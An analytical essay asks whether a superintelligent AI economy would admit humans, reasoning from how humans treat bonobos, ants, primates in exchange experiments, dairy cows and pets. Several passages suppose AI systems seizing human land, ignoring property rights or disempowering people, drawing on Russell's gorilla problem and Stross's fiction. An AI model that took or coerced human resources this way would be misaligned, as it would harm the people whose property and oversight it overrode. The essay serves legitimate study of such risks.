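# Whether superintelligent AI would admit humans into its economy: the comparison with bonobos and other animals

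## The question and the argument from apes

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than any human at nearly all tasks. Nobody has built one. If somebody did, AI systems might take over most production and exchange, and people would then depend on their standing in this AI economy. The question is whether the AI systems would admit humans, meaning honour their offers, contracts and property claims. One pessimistic argument compares humans with the other apes. Humans are far more capable than other apes and run an economy in which no other ape takes part as a worker, buyer or landowner. Superintelligent AI might exclude humans from its economy in the same way.

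No AI economy exists yet. In late 2026, AI systems write software, handle office work and do parts of research projects, but people still set the priorities, own the companies and sign the contracts.

### The bonobo's position

Bonobos make a good test case because they and chimpanzees are our closest living relatives. Bonobos share nearly 99% of their DNA with humans, according to AP's *A rare sanctuary in Congo looks after baby bonobos* (2026). In the wild they live only in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, in lowland forest south of the Congo River. *Pan paniscus* (Fruth et al., 2016), their entry on the international Red List of threatened species, puts their potential range at 563,330 square kilometres, of which 28% is suitable for them. Only about a quarter of that suitable forest is legally protected, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Study Sheds Light on Forgotten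 Apes*.

Nobody has a good count of bonobos. Fruth et al. gave a minimum of 15,000 to 20,000 when surveyors had covered 30% of the historic range, while the conservation group WWF gives a range of 10,000 to 50,000. AP reports roughly 20,000, down from an estimated 100,000 in the 1980s, but that fivefold fall is a rough figure because so much of the forest is unsurveyed. Numbers may not have fallen recently in Salonga National Park, the largest stronghold, where the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Endangered Bonobo Population Stable in Congo* reports 8,000 to 18,000 adults and no apparent change since 2000.

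Bonobos have no influence over the prices that decide what happens to the forest. Hunters kill them mostly for the commercial bushmeat trade. Fruth et al. cite an estimate that hunters take nine tons of bushmeat, from all species, out of a single 50,000-square-kilometre landscape every day to meet demand from cities and badly paid soldiers. After hunting, the main threat is clearing for small farms. Oil palm could grow on 99.2% of the bonobo's range, so plantations may become a larger threat. National and international law forbids killing or capturing a bonobo for any purpose, but in most places hardly anyone enforces it. Enforcement seems to help, since bonobo numbers held steady from 2006 to 2015 in one well-guarded sector of Salonga.

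People do sometimes spend money because of bonobos. In 2025 the Congolese authorities suggested "bonobo credits", modelled on carbon credits, which would pay communities for keeping forest standing. AP reports that the programme had yet to take off by May 2026. *Before tourists can see bonobos, trackers must earn their trust* (Butler 2026) describes how trackers in Salonga are getting a group of about 60 bonobos used to people. Schemes like these would make living bonobos valuable to some people, but the payments would go to people rather than to the bonobos.

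### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument from apes runs like this:

1. When the gap in ability between two parties is large enough, the weaker party's work and institutions are worth nothing to the stronger.
2. The stronger party builds an economy that the weaker cannot follow.
3. The stronger party controls the resources on which both depend.
4. So the weaker party gets only what the stronger chooses to give it.

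Bonobos fit this whole description. No firm hires them, and they know nothing about the palm-oil market. Governments, companies and armed groups control the forest. Bonobos owe what security they have to park guards, sanctuary staff and a law that humans wrote and could repeal. The argument then says that humans would be in the same position relative to superintelligence.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The first two premises imply only that two economies would run side by side with little exchange between them, which need not hurt anyone. Bonobos could live on fruit, outside the human economy, wherever people had no use for their forest. The harm begins when the stronger party wants the weaker party's land and can take it.

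Premise 1, however, claims more than the argument needs. The argument would still hold if human work had some value, as long as it was worth less than the effort of getting it, or less than the food and land it takes to keep a human alive.

### Gorillas, Economics 2.0 and Homo erectus

The comparison is well known as the gorilla problem, a name from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas live in a world that humans dominate, and according to Shortform's *Human Compatible Summary*, humans might come to hold a similar status beside superior AI. According to The Next Web's account of the book, Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are substantially more intelligent than people.

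That is a question about control, so it bears on premise 3 and hardly on the other two. Even if gorillas wove baskets for sale, humans could still take their forest. Russell's proposed remedy also concerns control. He wants AI to be built differently, so that machines stay beneficial to people, and what people might have to sell plays little part in his proposal.

The fullest treatment of premise 2 is in fiction. In Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005), machine and posthuman intelligences run a system of exchange called Economics 2.0. *Speculations on the Future of Economic Models* (Marszalski 2021) recounts how this system makes human capitalism obsolete because its algorithms allocate resources better than markets do. People cannot join it just by studying hard. "You can't retrain as a seagull", one character remarks, and he thinks retooling for Economics 2.0 is just as hard. Some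 people in the novel upload their minds to computers and run copies of themselves to work faster, but the copies still think like humans and still fall behind. A mind with enough extensions to take full advantage of the system no longer has a continuous consciousness and is reduced to a log of bids and requests passing between software agents.

Late in the book, new arrivals at a human refuge on Saturn read in their orientation guide that "true participation in Economics 2.0 is not possible without dehumanizing cognitive surgery". The guide says that food, housing and power are free, and that their new society is richer than any they have heard of but a poverty-stricken backwater compared with its neighbours. It lists signing financial contracts with anyone who runs Economics 2.0 as legal but stupid. Meanwhile, the advanced intelligences are dismantling the inner planets to make computers.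 Their half-built shell of processors has dimmed the sunlight on Earth so much that plants are starving, and one of the main characters is running for office on a promise to build a starship and evacuate everyone.

Stross's novel is not evidence of what AI systems will do, but it distinguishes between being shut out of a richer economy and being in danger, which the argument tends to conflate. Exclusion does his refugees surprisingly little harm, since they trade with one another and live well, but they are in danger because their neighbours want the planets.

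An economy that humans cannot follow can also arise in less exotic ways, without anyone deciding to shut humans out. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* describes an ordinary battery company that replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, a program that finds good designs by varying and selecting them. It then replaces its workers with robots and its chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each change is good for profits. After these changes, only the customers and perhaps some shareholders connect the company to anything humans want. In the next step of the thought experiment, an algorithm owns the company too.

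*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) applies the same worry to investors. It argues that the best returns may come from new kinds of capital, such as ownership of minds, AI systems or computing power. People who hold most of the old capital could fail to move into these new kinds, partly because switching is costly and partly because they cannot make sense of them. An index fund might avoid this problem if it could still track the whole economy. This version of premise 2 is milder than the one in the novel and easier to believe, since it requires human owners only to be slow and badly informed, not incapable of taking part.

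The examples of chimpanzees and *Homo erectus*, an extinct relative of modern humans, extend the argument from work to institutions. Chimpanzees have an elaborate social order in which they know their relatives, do each other favours, remember whom to trust and fight something close to wars with neighbouring bands. *Homo erectus* made stone tools, probably engraved the shells found at Trinil in Java, and may have had a light division of labour. None of this led humans to respect property rights for either species. Humans never joined the chimpanzees' system or extended their own to include it. Chimpanzees now live in marginal habitats or in zoos, with some help from people who like them. By the same reasoning, superintelligence might disregard human land registries and courts, much as a logging company disregards chimpanzee alliances.

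*Homo erectus* is the weaker example, because nobody knows how, if at all, it interacted with our own species. In both cases, the species also lacked written titles or contracts that a newcomer could take over and keep using. When the human line pulled ahead, there were no fiduciary agents (people bound to manage another's assets in that other's interest) whom an ape could have hired. Humans have these institutions and are building AI systems in a world that already depends on them. The institutions might not last, but the apes' failure to keep a share is poor evidence about what happens to a party that starts out with legal title to its assets.

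The choice of apes is open to challenge. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parable of sparrows who plan to raise an owl as their servant by pointing out that many other animal analogies are available. It argues that the outcome is overwhelmingly mutualism, conflict avoidance or indifference, none of which is a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to the choice of species, but indifference is less safe than the paper suggests, because a palm-oil grower can be indifferent to bonobos and still clear the trees they sleep in.

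### Four positions, and the price of a deal

"Only what the stronger chooses to give" could describe a comfortable pension or a cage, so it helps to distinguish four positions a being can hold in an economy. A trader sells work or goods, an owner lives on assets, a dependant lives on what others provide, and property belongs to somebody else. These positions can overlap. A retired nurse who rents out a flat and draws a state pension is both an owner and a dependant.

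Some bonobos have a position in the human economy, as dependants or as property. The dependants include orphaned infants at Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary on the edge of Kinshasa, where AP found foster mothers who bottle-feed them and look after them for years. An infant that poachers sell, or use as a lure to draw adults within gun range, is property in practice, regardless of the law. No bonobo is a trader or an owner, and most wild bonobos hold none of the four positions.

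Traders and owners have admission to the economy, but a well-kept dependant can live better than a trader whom everyone treats correctly and pays next to nothing. Explaining how this happens requires two more terms. A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. The surplus is the value an exchange creates beyond what each side could have had without it.

Suppose an AI system needs a building inspected. Its own machine could do the job at a cost of 30. A human inspector could do it equally well, and she will accept anything above 20, her outside option, because she can earn that elsewhere. Any price between 20 and 30 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and the surplus to be divided is 30 − 20 = 10. At a price of 25 they split it evenly. At 20.1 the AI system gains 9.9 and she gains 0.1, or 1% of the surplus. This is still full admission, because the AI system made her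 an offer, honoured the contract and paid on time.

The price depends largely on what each side could do without the other. If a hundred inspectors want the job, they will bid the price down towards 20. Her outside option of 20 can also fall. Suppose AI firms buy up the land on which her other employers worked, and it drops to 5. The surplus from the inspection grows to 25, but a price of 5.1 is now enough for her to accept. At that price she still gains 0.1 from the deal, even though her income has fallen by about three quarters.

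If her outside option stays at 20 but the cost of the machine falls from 30 to 19, no price suits both sides any more, so there is no deal, even though her work is as good as before. This is premise 1 on a small scale. It requires only that the AI system have a cheaper way to get the same thing done, not that it have contempt for human work.

Bonobos don't negotiate prices with humans at all. This may be because they have nothing that humans would pay for, or because humans have no way to make and enforce an agreement with them. Experiments on animal exchange can help determine which explanation is right. If the obstacle is making and enforcing agreements, much of the comparison may fail for humans, who can talk, read contracts and show up for work.

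## Why humans rarely trade with animals

Making and keeping an agreement requires abilities such as understanding an offer, remembering it, waiting for payment and leaving others' goods alone. An animal without these abilities could be excluded from an economy even if its work were worth paying for.

### Why nobody hires ants

People who doubt that superintelligence would trade with humans sometimes point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) replies that ants could do plenty of work worth paying for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to cracks that people can't reach, chase other insects off crops, or leave a house when asked. Humans can kill ants and take their food, but they can't get most of this work by force.

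Grace then estimates a wage. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants need 2 kilograms, which costs around $3 if they are fed sugar. She raises this to $5 because the ants would have to earn more than they get by foraging. To estimate how much they could clean, she uses a colony of meat ants that takes perhaps three weeks to strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial. That is about 70 grams a day, more than the roughly 50 grams of crumbs she guesses fall on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour, compared with $5 a day for the million ants.

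These figures are very rough, and the cafeteria is an odd example, since ants will carry off crumbs without a wage. The owner would be paying for ants to arrive at closing time, clean the whole floor and then leave. Grace's point is that nobody can arrange this, because humans can't tell ants what they want done or that payment would follow. Ants may also lack the concepts, or the memory and stable identity, needed to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. Even a very crude agreement would help both sides, such as a plate of honey in the garden if every ant leaves the house at once. AI systems can communicate with people, so Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants would not arise between AI and humans.

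Grace's argument challenges premise 1 of the argument from apes, that a large enough gap in ability makes the weaker party's work worthless. The gap between humans and ants is enormous, yet ants might still be worth hiring at $5 a day. But Grace concedes that the cases differ in an important way, because ants can do things that humans can't, while AI systems may eventually do everything that humans do. She expects humans to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while.

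Readers of the essay pressed her on this concession. One reply lists four conditions for trade with ants. Communication must take little effort, colonies must keep their bargains, there must be useful tasks that they do reliably, and humans must have no cheaper technology for the same tasks. The fourth condition can fail even when the other three hold. If engineers could build a pipe-cleaning robot that cost less to run than the sugar, or breed ants that ate less and asked for less, nobody would hire ordinary ants, however well they could talk. By the same reasoning, an AI system would not pay people to pedal generators if it had a better way to make electricity. The building inspector likewise lost her job to a cheaper machine, although she could talk to the AI system well.

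I think this reply succeeds against any hope that communication alone would keep humans employed.

 It doesn't rescue the ant comparison, however, because cheaper machines are not the reason why humans don't hire ants today.

Another reply is that the real obstacle is animals' inability to think, rather than their inability to communicate. An ant colony that had agreed to clean a cafeteria would still have to judge when the floor was clean and notice that the janitor had moved the bin. Ants probably can't do that, but many jobs require much less understanding. A dog can learn to perform a particular action on a signal, which would be enough for a good deal of cleaning. One dog owner would gladly give their dog many treats to stop eating deer droppings, which can lead to expensive visits to the vet. Both would gain from the deal, and it fails only because the owner can't get the dog to understand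 it.

Two further replies concern whether a bargain would hold. The first is that some humans would take an offer such as "leave this land and live" as an insult and try to sabotage whoever made it. If even 1% of people did this, the damage could outweigh what an AI system gained from dealing with the rest. The second is that the offer is closer to a threat than a trade. If ants offered to leave a house for $1 when poison costs $20, the householder might call this extortion and buy the poison anyway. The outcome depends on who controls the house, so the example has more to do with premise 3, the stronger party's control of resources, than with the value of anyone's work.

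### Chimpanzees with carrots and grapes

Apes are a better test than ants, since they can handle objects, learn from people and recognise individuals. To trade, an ape must at least value one good above another, give up the less valued good to get the better one, trust the other side to hand over its good in return, and respect what others possess.

In *Chimpanzee Autarky*, Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008) tested whether chimpanzees would give up food they could eat to get food they liked better. Earlier experiments had mostly used tokens, which a chimpanzee loses nothing by giving away. The team tested 14 adults, ten at a research centre in Bastrop, Texas, and four at a language research centre in Georgia. Three of the four in Georgia had received language training since infancy.

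The Texas chimpanzees had already learned to swap tokens for food, but teaching them to swap one food for another was still difficult. The experimenters gave them popcorn, which they disliked, and offered grapes, which they loved, in exchange. The chimpanzees offered many other objects from their surroundings but rarely the popcorn. They may have hoped to trade something worthless, or they may not have understood what the experimenter wanted. With more training, all ten learned to swap carrots for grapes.

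In the main test, an experimenter handed each Texas chimpanzee 30 pieces of one food and offered to swap them, one for one, for pieces of another. The chimpanzee could eat or trade each piece. The Georgia group had a similar test with 20 trials per session. The researchers had also offered both foods side by side, to measure how often each group chose the better one without having to trade for it.

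| Group | Food in hand | Food on offer | Chose the offered food in a free choice | Traded for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Carrot | Grape | 90% | 93% |
| Texas | Cucumber | Grape | 83% | 52% |
| Texas | Apple | Grape | 79% | 2% |
| Georgia | Cucumber | M&M sweet | 100% | 96% |
| Georgia | Cucumber | Sweet potato | 100% | 68% |
| Georgia | Sweet potato | M&M sweet | 100% | 63% |

The chimpanzees clearly valued some foods over others and could exchange them. They almost never traded a food they preferred for one they liked less, and none gave up a grape for apple or an M&M for anything. But they passed up many trades that would have left them better off, especially when the two foods were close in value. Most strikingly, chimpanzees that preferred grapes to apple about four times out of five kept and ate nearly all their apple rather than trade it for grapes. Individuals also varied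 a great deal. One Texas chimpanzee never traded any cucumber, while another traded every piece in nine sessions out of ten.

Brosnan and colleagues suggest two explanations, which may both be true. The first is the risk of being cheated. A chimpanzee that hands over food first may get nothing back, so it should trade only when the expected gain is large or the food in hand is worth little. The pattern in the table fits this explanation. The researchers also cite the fact that the experimenters never cheated as support, but they didn't test an experimenter who did, so the evidence that reputation matters to chimpanzees in this setting is weak.

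Their other explanation is about property. Chimpanzees have norms of possession, which protect what an individual is holding, but they seem to lack norms of ownership, which would protect things it has put down. An animal that has to carry all its goods can't store them for later trade or specialise in producing one thing, and it can trade only when it meets a partner carrying something it wants. This could explain why chimpanzees almost never swap goods, although they return favours such as grooming and support, which can't be stolen, over hours, weeks or even months.

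These results count against a simple version of Grace's view, in which a shared language would be enough for trade. Chimpanzees don't barter goods even among themselves, and the Georgia chimpanzees behaved much like the Texas ones despite all their training. Four animals tested on different foods can't rule out an effect of language, and bonobos may differ from chimpanzees. Still, trust and ownership seem to be missing as well as language.

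### Monkeys with money

Monkeys can get further with trade if humans supply the institutions. For *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases* (2006), Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos introduced a currency to a colony of capuchin monkeys. The researchers built a separate cage with openings through which the monkeys could deal with experimenters, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkey Business* calls a "monkey marketplace". *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* describes how the monkeys, who had learned to hand over tokens for food, chose between experimenters selling different foods at different prices. When prices or their budgets changed, the monkeys adjusted their purchases as a rational buyer would in economic theory.

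The capuchins also made some of the same mistakes as people. *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* describes a test with two sellers of apple. One showed the monkey a single piece and, once paid, added a second piece half the time. The other showed two pieces and took one away half the time. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred the seller who sometimes added a piece. The researchers concluded that capuchins, like people, judge a deal against what they first saw. The preference might also reflect a useful distrust of sellers who hand over less than they show.

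In the market, the monkeys had to do little more than value goods and exchange them. They received their food immediately, so they needed little trust, and the cage kept each side's goods separate. Their grasp of money may also be limited. Brosnan and colleagues note that in other token experiments, both capuchins and chimpanzees kept returning the token linked with the best food, even when that food wasn't available.

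Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali bargain with humans without laboratory training. They steal visitors' belongings and return them, usually to temple staff, in exchange for food. For *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* (2021), Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed the monkeys on 273 days in 2015 and 2016, when the population numbered 333. The monkeys have probably been doing this for at least 30 years. Leca and colleagues describe the behaviour as specific to Uluwatu, but *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* cites reports from other populations in Bali.

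The monkeys get better at stealing objects and trading them back with age. Juveniles succeeded in 39.1% of their attempted thefts and adults in 68.8%. When somebody offered food for a stolen object, juveniles completed the exchange 72.4% of the time and adults 92%. An exchange counted as complete if the monkey stayed nearby, didn't break the object and returned it for at least one piece of food.

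Adults also learn what humans value. Staff tried to trade food for 98.7% of stolen phones, cameras, wallets and similar items, and 90.6% of glasses, but only 8.4% of empty containers such as phone cases and camera bags. To test whether the monkeys knew the difference, the researchers offered 15 of them a choice between a more valued object (glasses or a phone) and a less valued one (a hat or a shoe). The five adults took the more valued object in 70 of 80 trials, while the five juveniles did so in only 45 of 80, close to chance. When adults held something valuable, they waited for more offers of food before returning it and more often refused the food they liked least.

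So the macaques can value things, exchange them and show some patience. However, they keep the glasses until the food arrives rather than give them up for a promise. They show no respect for possession, since every exchange begins with a theft. Once a monkey has the glasses, trading them for an egg leaves both sides better off than no deal, but the visitors and staff would have been better off still without the monkey.

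The macaques' success also complicates premise 3. Their bartering works because they hold something that humans want back undamaged and can't easily seize. A much weaker party can evidently bargain from that position, at least while the stronger one tolerates it. The temple staff tolerate the monkeys and feed them fruit and vegetables every day, so the monkeys depend on people as well as stealing from them.

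None of the humans in these cases were trading for useful work. The Texas experimenters traded grapes for carrots they had just handed out, the people trading with the capuchins gave apple for their own tokens, and the temple staff traded to get back stolen goods. The studies show that apes and monkeys can make simple exchanges when people arrange them, but not that anyone would hire a bonobo if it could sign a contract. Bonobos may well lack both useful skills and the means to make a deal.

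But a bonobo might have land to sell as well as labour. Palm-oil companies could want the forest it lives in, and they pay other landholders for land. They don't make the bonobo an offer, because it has no title that a buyer must respect and no way to negotiate a sale. Its lack of useful abilities explains very little about why no one buys its land.

### Humans on the other side of the deal

Humans would enter an AI economy with most of the abilities and institutions that the chimpanzees lacked. They can discuss an offer, write down its terms and wait a year for payment. Their laws protect goods they leave in a warehouse. AI systems also learn from human text, including contracts, statutes and price lists, so they would not need to work out human institutions from scratch, whereas bonobos left no records for humans to learn from.

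This weakens the part of premise 1 that concerns institutions. Under chimpanzee possession norms, a newcomer can learn only who is holding what, while an AI system could use a land registry to find out who owns a field, and so whom to pay, even when the owner is absent. The AI system could equally well ignore the registry and take the field if nothing stopped it, so this doesn't weaken premise 3.

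Magnus Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, makes a more general objection to the comparison. He argues that humans differ from chimpanzees by two steps from nothing to something, which nobody can repeat. One was symbolic language, which made science and other abstract knowledge possible. The other was cumulative technology, in which each generation improves on the tools of the last. An AI system could have better physics or harvest more energy, but it couldn't be the first to have physics at all. Vinding also points out that chimpanzees beat humans at some working-memory tasks. He attributes much of the present gap to thousands of years of shared culture rather than to bigger brains alone.

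If he is right, humans could understand a superintelligence in a way that chimpanzees can't understand a parliament. Vinding quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Vinding also quotes the writer Ramez Naam on a computer built around a star. People can already calculate limits on how much such a computer could compute, and they know that messages between two such computers could travel no faster than light. Similarly, humans could use economics and game theory to learn something about how advanced AI systems would compete for resources.

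This is a good objection to the strongest form of premise 2, in which humans cannot understand the AI economy at all. It is less helpful to a person deciding whether to sign a particular contract. She could know that AI firms respond to scarcity and still not know what a new kind of computing asset was worth or which clause would make her lose her house. The refugees in Stross's novel know that Economics 2.0 exists, and their guide still advises them not to sign anything.

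Vinding's example from chess has a similar limit. Elo ratings predict how often one player will beat another. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the highest any human has reached is 2882, and estimates put the best possible machine at around 3600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner, which suggests there may be less room above humans than people imagine. But with a gap of 700 points, the weaker player scores only about 1.5%. Odds like that in a contest over land or energy would be bad for humans even if they were fairly close to the ceiling. Chess is also a narrow game, as Vinding acknowledges, so its ceiling is weak evidence about the ceiling for running an economy.

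*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* presents arguments on both sides of whether a comparable gap could open again. It first notes that greater intelligence doesn't generally bring dominance among animals. Chimpanzees don't dominate the forest, for example, and lions and leopards sometimes kill them. Humans seem to have crossed some threshold that chimpanzees haven't, but we can't infer from this one case whether there is another threshold above us.

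Several contributors think AI could cross a threshold of this kind. A human expert takes 20 to 30 years to raise and train, whereas an AI system might copy itself in seconds or minutes. It could be expert in every field at once and apply a result from one field to another without waiting for people to notice the connection, and it need not lose its expertise to old age. Speed might matter just as much. One contributor imagines being awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally, and expects to be hopelessly behind after a few such days.

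A faster rate of cultural accumulation may be enough to open a second gap in power. Others reply that a species either accumulates knowledge across generations or it doesn't, and that because humans do, only the rate can still change. But early humans had language and tools long before they farmed, and for most of that time they had nothing like their present power over other apes. If slow cultural accumulation eventually produced that imbalance, much faster accumulation by AI systems could produce another without any new kind of ability. Vinding's emphasis on culture is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that a second gap will open than he suggests.

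However, one party can be less powerful than another and still be able to trade with it. Grace considers the objection that AI systems would have concepts that humans could not grasp, and answers that a productive deal needs very few concepts. An ant that understood "go over there and we won't kill you" could benefit from a deal. A human could sell a field to an AI system without understanding what it planned to build there, as long as she understood the price and believed that it would pay. Humans have long understood enough to trade, and faster or cleverer AI would not change that, though AI systems might lose a lot by waiting for human answers.

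That minimum is low, and meeting it doesn't secure a good price. A bonobo that could exchange its forest for a crate of bananas would meet it, but would soon go hungry. Humans would be in a much better position because they can compare offers, hire advisers and refuse. Whether refusing would help them depends on premise 3, since an AI system that could take the field by force would have no need to improve its offer.

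Better communication does not always turn an animal into a trader either. Dogs can follow instructions, wait for rewards and do work that people value. But people own them, decide what they receive and breed them to be easier to manage.

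## What animals inside human economies receive

Farm animals are property, and because farmers keep accounts, we can work out what an animal gets in return for what it produces. The average American dairy cow gave 24,390 pounds (about 11 tonnes) of milk in 2025, according to USDA's *Milk Production, Disposition, and Income 2025 Summary* (2026). At the average price of $21.19 per hundred pounds, that milk was worth about $5,170.

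### A dairy cow's accounts

*Economic Review of Milk Costs in 2024 and Projections for 2025* (Zwilling, 2025) compares the income from a dairy cow with the cost of keeping her on Illinois farms. In 2024 the average cow's milk brought in $5,090. Feed cost $11.64 per hundred pounds of milk, or about $2,740 for the year, including some feed for the young cows that would replace her. Other cash costs came to about $1,360. That left about $990 for labour, interest, and wear on buildings and machines. With these included, the total cost was $5,499, so the farm lost $409 per cow. In each of the last ten years, Illinois farms have covered their feed and cash costs but not their full costs.

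A dairy cow receives only her upkeep. The farm's owner keeps whatever is left after costs, but in Illinois that is poor pay for the work. Many farms compete to sell the same product, which holds the price down, so much of the benefit probably goes to people who buy milk.

A dairy cow's feed is not a wage, because it depends on what she needs to keep producing, not on what her milk is worth. Between 2023 and 2024, the Illinois milk price rose by $0.79 per hundred pounds, while spending on feed fell by $1.14. A worker with a share in the sales would have gained from the higher price, but the cow received the feed she needed, which cost less in 2024. A cow that gives more milk may get more feed, but only because she needs more to produce it.

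The USDA Economic Research Service's *Milk Cost of Production Estimates* explains how government economists calculate such costs. They value what a farmer puts in at his outside option: his unpaid hours at the wage he could earn off the farm, his land at the rent another farmer would pay, and his savings at the interest they could earn elsewhere. A cow can't leave for a better farm, so the economists count her feed, bedding and medicine as costs but put no price on her time. They count the sale of cull cows, those removed from the herd, as income.

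Farmers keep a dairy cow only as long as keeping her pays. *An Empirical Analysis on the Longevity of Dairy Cows* reports that dairy cows in industrialised countries leave the herd at between 4.5 and 6.5 years old, compared with a natural lifespan of about 20 years. Dutch farmers gave poor fertility, udder infections and bad feet as their main reasons for culling in 2011. The 20-year figure may be too high for modern breeds. *Keeping Dairy Cows for Longer* reports that Canadian Holsteins that die of natural causes live 9.1 years on average. But farmers cull most cows before they can grow old, so this average probably understates how long a healthy Holstein could live.

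A healthy cow can still be worth replacing. *Longevity and Culling Reasons in Dairy Herds in Southern Brazil* notes that cows reach their highest yield only after their third calf or later, yet a farmer can sometimes make more money by replacing older cows with genetically improved young ones. The choice depends partly on the prices of cull cows and replacements. Cull cows sold for $168 per hundred pounds in March 2026, according to Idaho Business Review's *Feed costs moved to the highest level since May 2025* (2026), so a 1,400-pound cow would bring about $2,350. A replacement cost $3,130 in the second quarter of the year, according to RFD News' *Growing Dairy Herd Lifts Milk Despite Replacement Costs*. The swap therefore costs about $780, and the farmer will make it if he expects the new cow to earn at least that much more.

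If replacements become more expensive, a dairy cow gets to live longer even though nothing about her has changed. This happened in 2025, when the Center for Dairy Excellence reported that farmers were keeping more of the cows they would normally have culled.

### Why large numbers are not welfare

Cattle have become extremely common because they are useful to humans. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) compares mammals by biomass, the total weight of all living animals of a kind. Livestock and pets make up 59% of the total, humans 36% and wild mammals 5%. Cattle account for 38%, and farmed pigs weigh as much as all the world's whales, dolphins, seals and sea otters together.

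In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Since then, the total weight of wild mammals has fallen by more than half, while the combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has risen to about 1,100 million tonnes.

The figure for wild mammals is the least certain. Researchers had population totals for only about 6% of land species and used a statistical model to estimate the rest. A rival method gives 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Santini et al*, object that ten species make up about 85% of this weight, and that the method implies far more animals than most experts believe exist. The dispute matters little here, because even if wild land mammals weighed three times as much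 as the main estimate, all wild mammals would still make up less than a tenth of the total. The figures for birds are rougher. Poultry seem to outweigh wild birds, but their share of all bird biomass could be from 56% to 86%.

Measured by biomass, the human economy has been a huge success for cattle and a disaster for almost all other animals. But biomass only shows how much animal life people find worth keeping, not how long each animal lives. A farmer can maintain a herd of 100 cows that each live for 5 years, with 20 dying every year, or that each live for 20 years, with 5 dying every year.

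Breeding can also make animals more productive while making their lives worse. *Telomere Length in Neonatal Dairy Calves in Relation to Lifetime Parameters* links many years of breeding for milk to more health problems, lower fertility and poorer welfare. By the same reasoning, a large human population in an AI economy would not show that people were doing well. AI systems might keep many people because they were useful and cheap to feed.

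### Command and affection

Working animals and pets often live much better than livestock, but it is doubtful that they trade with humans. One reader of Katja Grace's essay on ants pointed out that humans almost never trade with animals, even though they can already communicate with many of them and some understand payment. A performing dog like Lassie gets food and affection, however much its trainer earns.

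Another reader replied that small trades with a cat were possible. A dog that sits for a treat makes a kind of exchange, and it can refuse to sit. But it usually can't work for someone else, and its owner decides whether it gets dinner.

Honeybees are harder to classify because a colony can swarm and leave. Some of Grace's readers thought this made beekeeping close to trade, with the bees getting a hive and the keeper getting honey. Others pointed out that keepers breed bees, move their hives and replace their honey with cheaper syrup. Keepers also try to prevent swarming, so even if the arrangement is trade, one side is trying to stop the other from leaving.

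Another suggestion was that pets live under something like the communism of a family, in which parents don't charge their children for care. This fits a well-loved dog fairly closely. Its owner may pay a vet far more than a new dog would cost, while a dairy farmer would usually cull a cow in the same condition. The dog's care depends on the owner's affection, so it can continue long after the dog has stopped being useful. Animals whose owners value only their work lack this protection. The number of working horses, for example, collapsed once engines could do the job more cheaply.

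Affection has its own dangers, though. Owners can like features that harm an animal, such as the flat faces that breeders have given bulldogs, which make it hard for them to breathe. Affection is also selective. Estimates of the world's dog population usually range from 700 million to 1 billion, including feral dogs, and in many places people keep some dogs as pets but shoot or poison strays. A pet that behaves as it always has can become a stray if its owner dies or loses interest.

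### Apes as dependants

Bonobos get some protection without being useful to humans or having an owner. The best-protected ones live at Lola ya Bonobo, a sanctuary near Kinshasa where foster mothers raise orphans. AP's *A rare sanctuary in Congo looks after baby bonobos away from poaching* (2026) reports that the sanctuary had 11 young bonobos and dozens of adults, some of which had been there since it opened in 2002. Staff rarely return bonobos to the wild, and preparing one for release can take years. Roughly 20,000 bonobos are left, so the sanctuary's residents are probably less than 1% of the species.

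Another Congolese sanctuary houses 227 chimpanzees and monkeys and buys more than four tons of fresh produce every week, according to the Lwiro Primate Fund's *Our Sanctuary*. That comes to about 2.5 kilograms per animal per day. The animals sell nothing in return, so their food depends on somebody being willing to fund it. Farmers earn money from the produce and keepers earn wages, so the sanctuary brings apes into the economy, but only as a reason for humans to pay one another.

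Laws that protect apes can serve human interests too. According to Africanews' *Inside the world’s only Bonobo rescue sanctuary in DRC* (2026), primate meat is illegal in Kinshasa partly because it can spread diseases such as Ebola. This is lucky for bonobos, since a law that also protects people may have more support. But a vaccine that made the meat safe would remove that reason for the ban, even though hunting would still harm bonobos just as much.

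Enforcement also needs outside money. African Wildlife Foundation's *Strengthening Wildlife Crime Prosecution Through First Responder Training in Lomako and Iyondji* describes a course that taught Congolese guards to investigate crime scenes and preserve evidence. The US Bureau of International Narcotics and Law Enforcement Affairs paid for it, so the security of some bonobos depends partly on US government funding. Protection may be working in at least one of these places, the Lomako-Yokokala reserve, which researchers surveyed in 2010 and 2023. African Wildlife Foundation's *Bonobo Protection in the DRC Shows Results* describes the trend there as hopeful, though the foundation works in the reserve and so is not a neutral judge.

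Outside the reserves, conservation competes with what people can earn from the land. In 2016 it still competed mainly with small farms, because logging and mining had not yet reached an industrial scale in the bonobo's range (Fruth et al.). For a family that farms to feed itself, a small payment might make standing forest worth more than another field.

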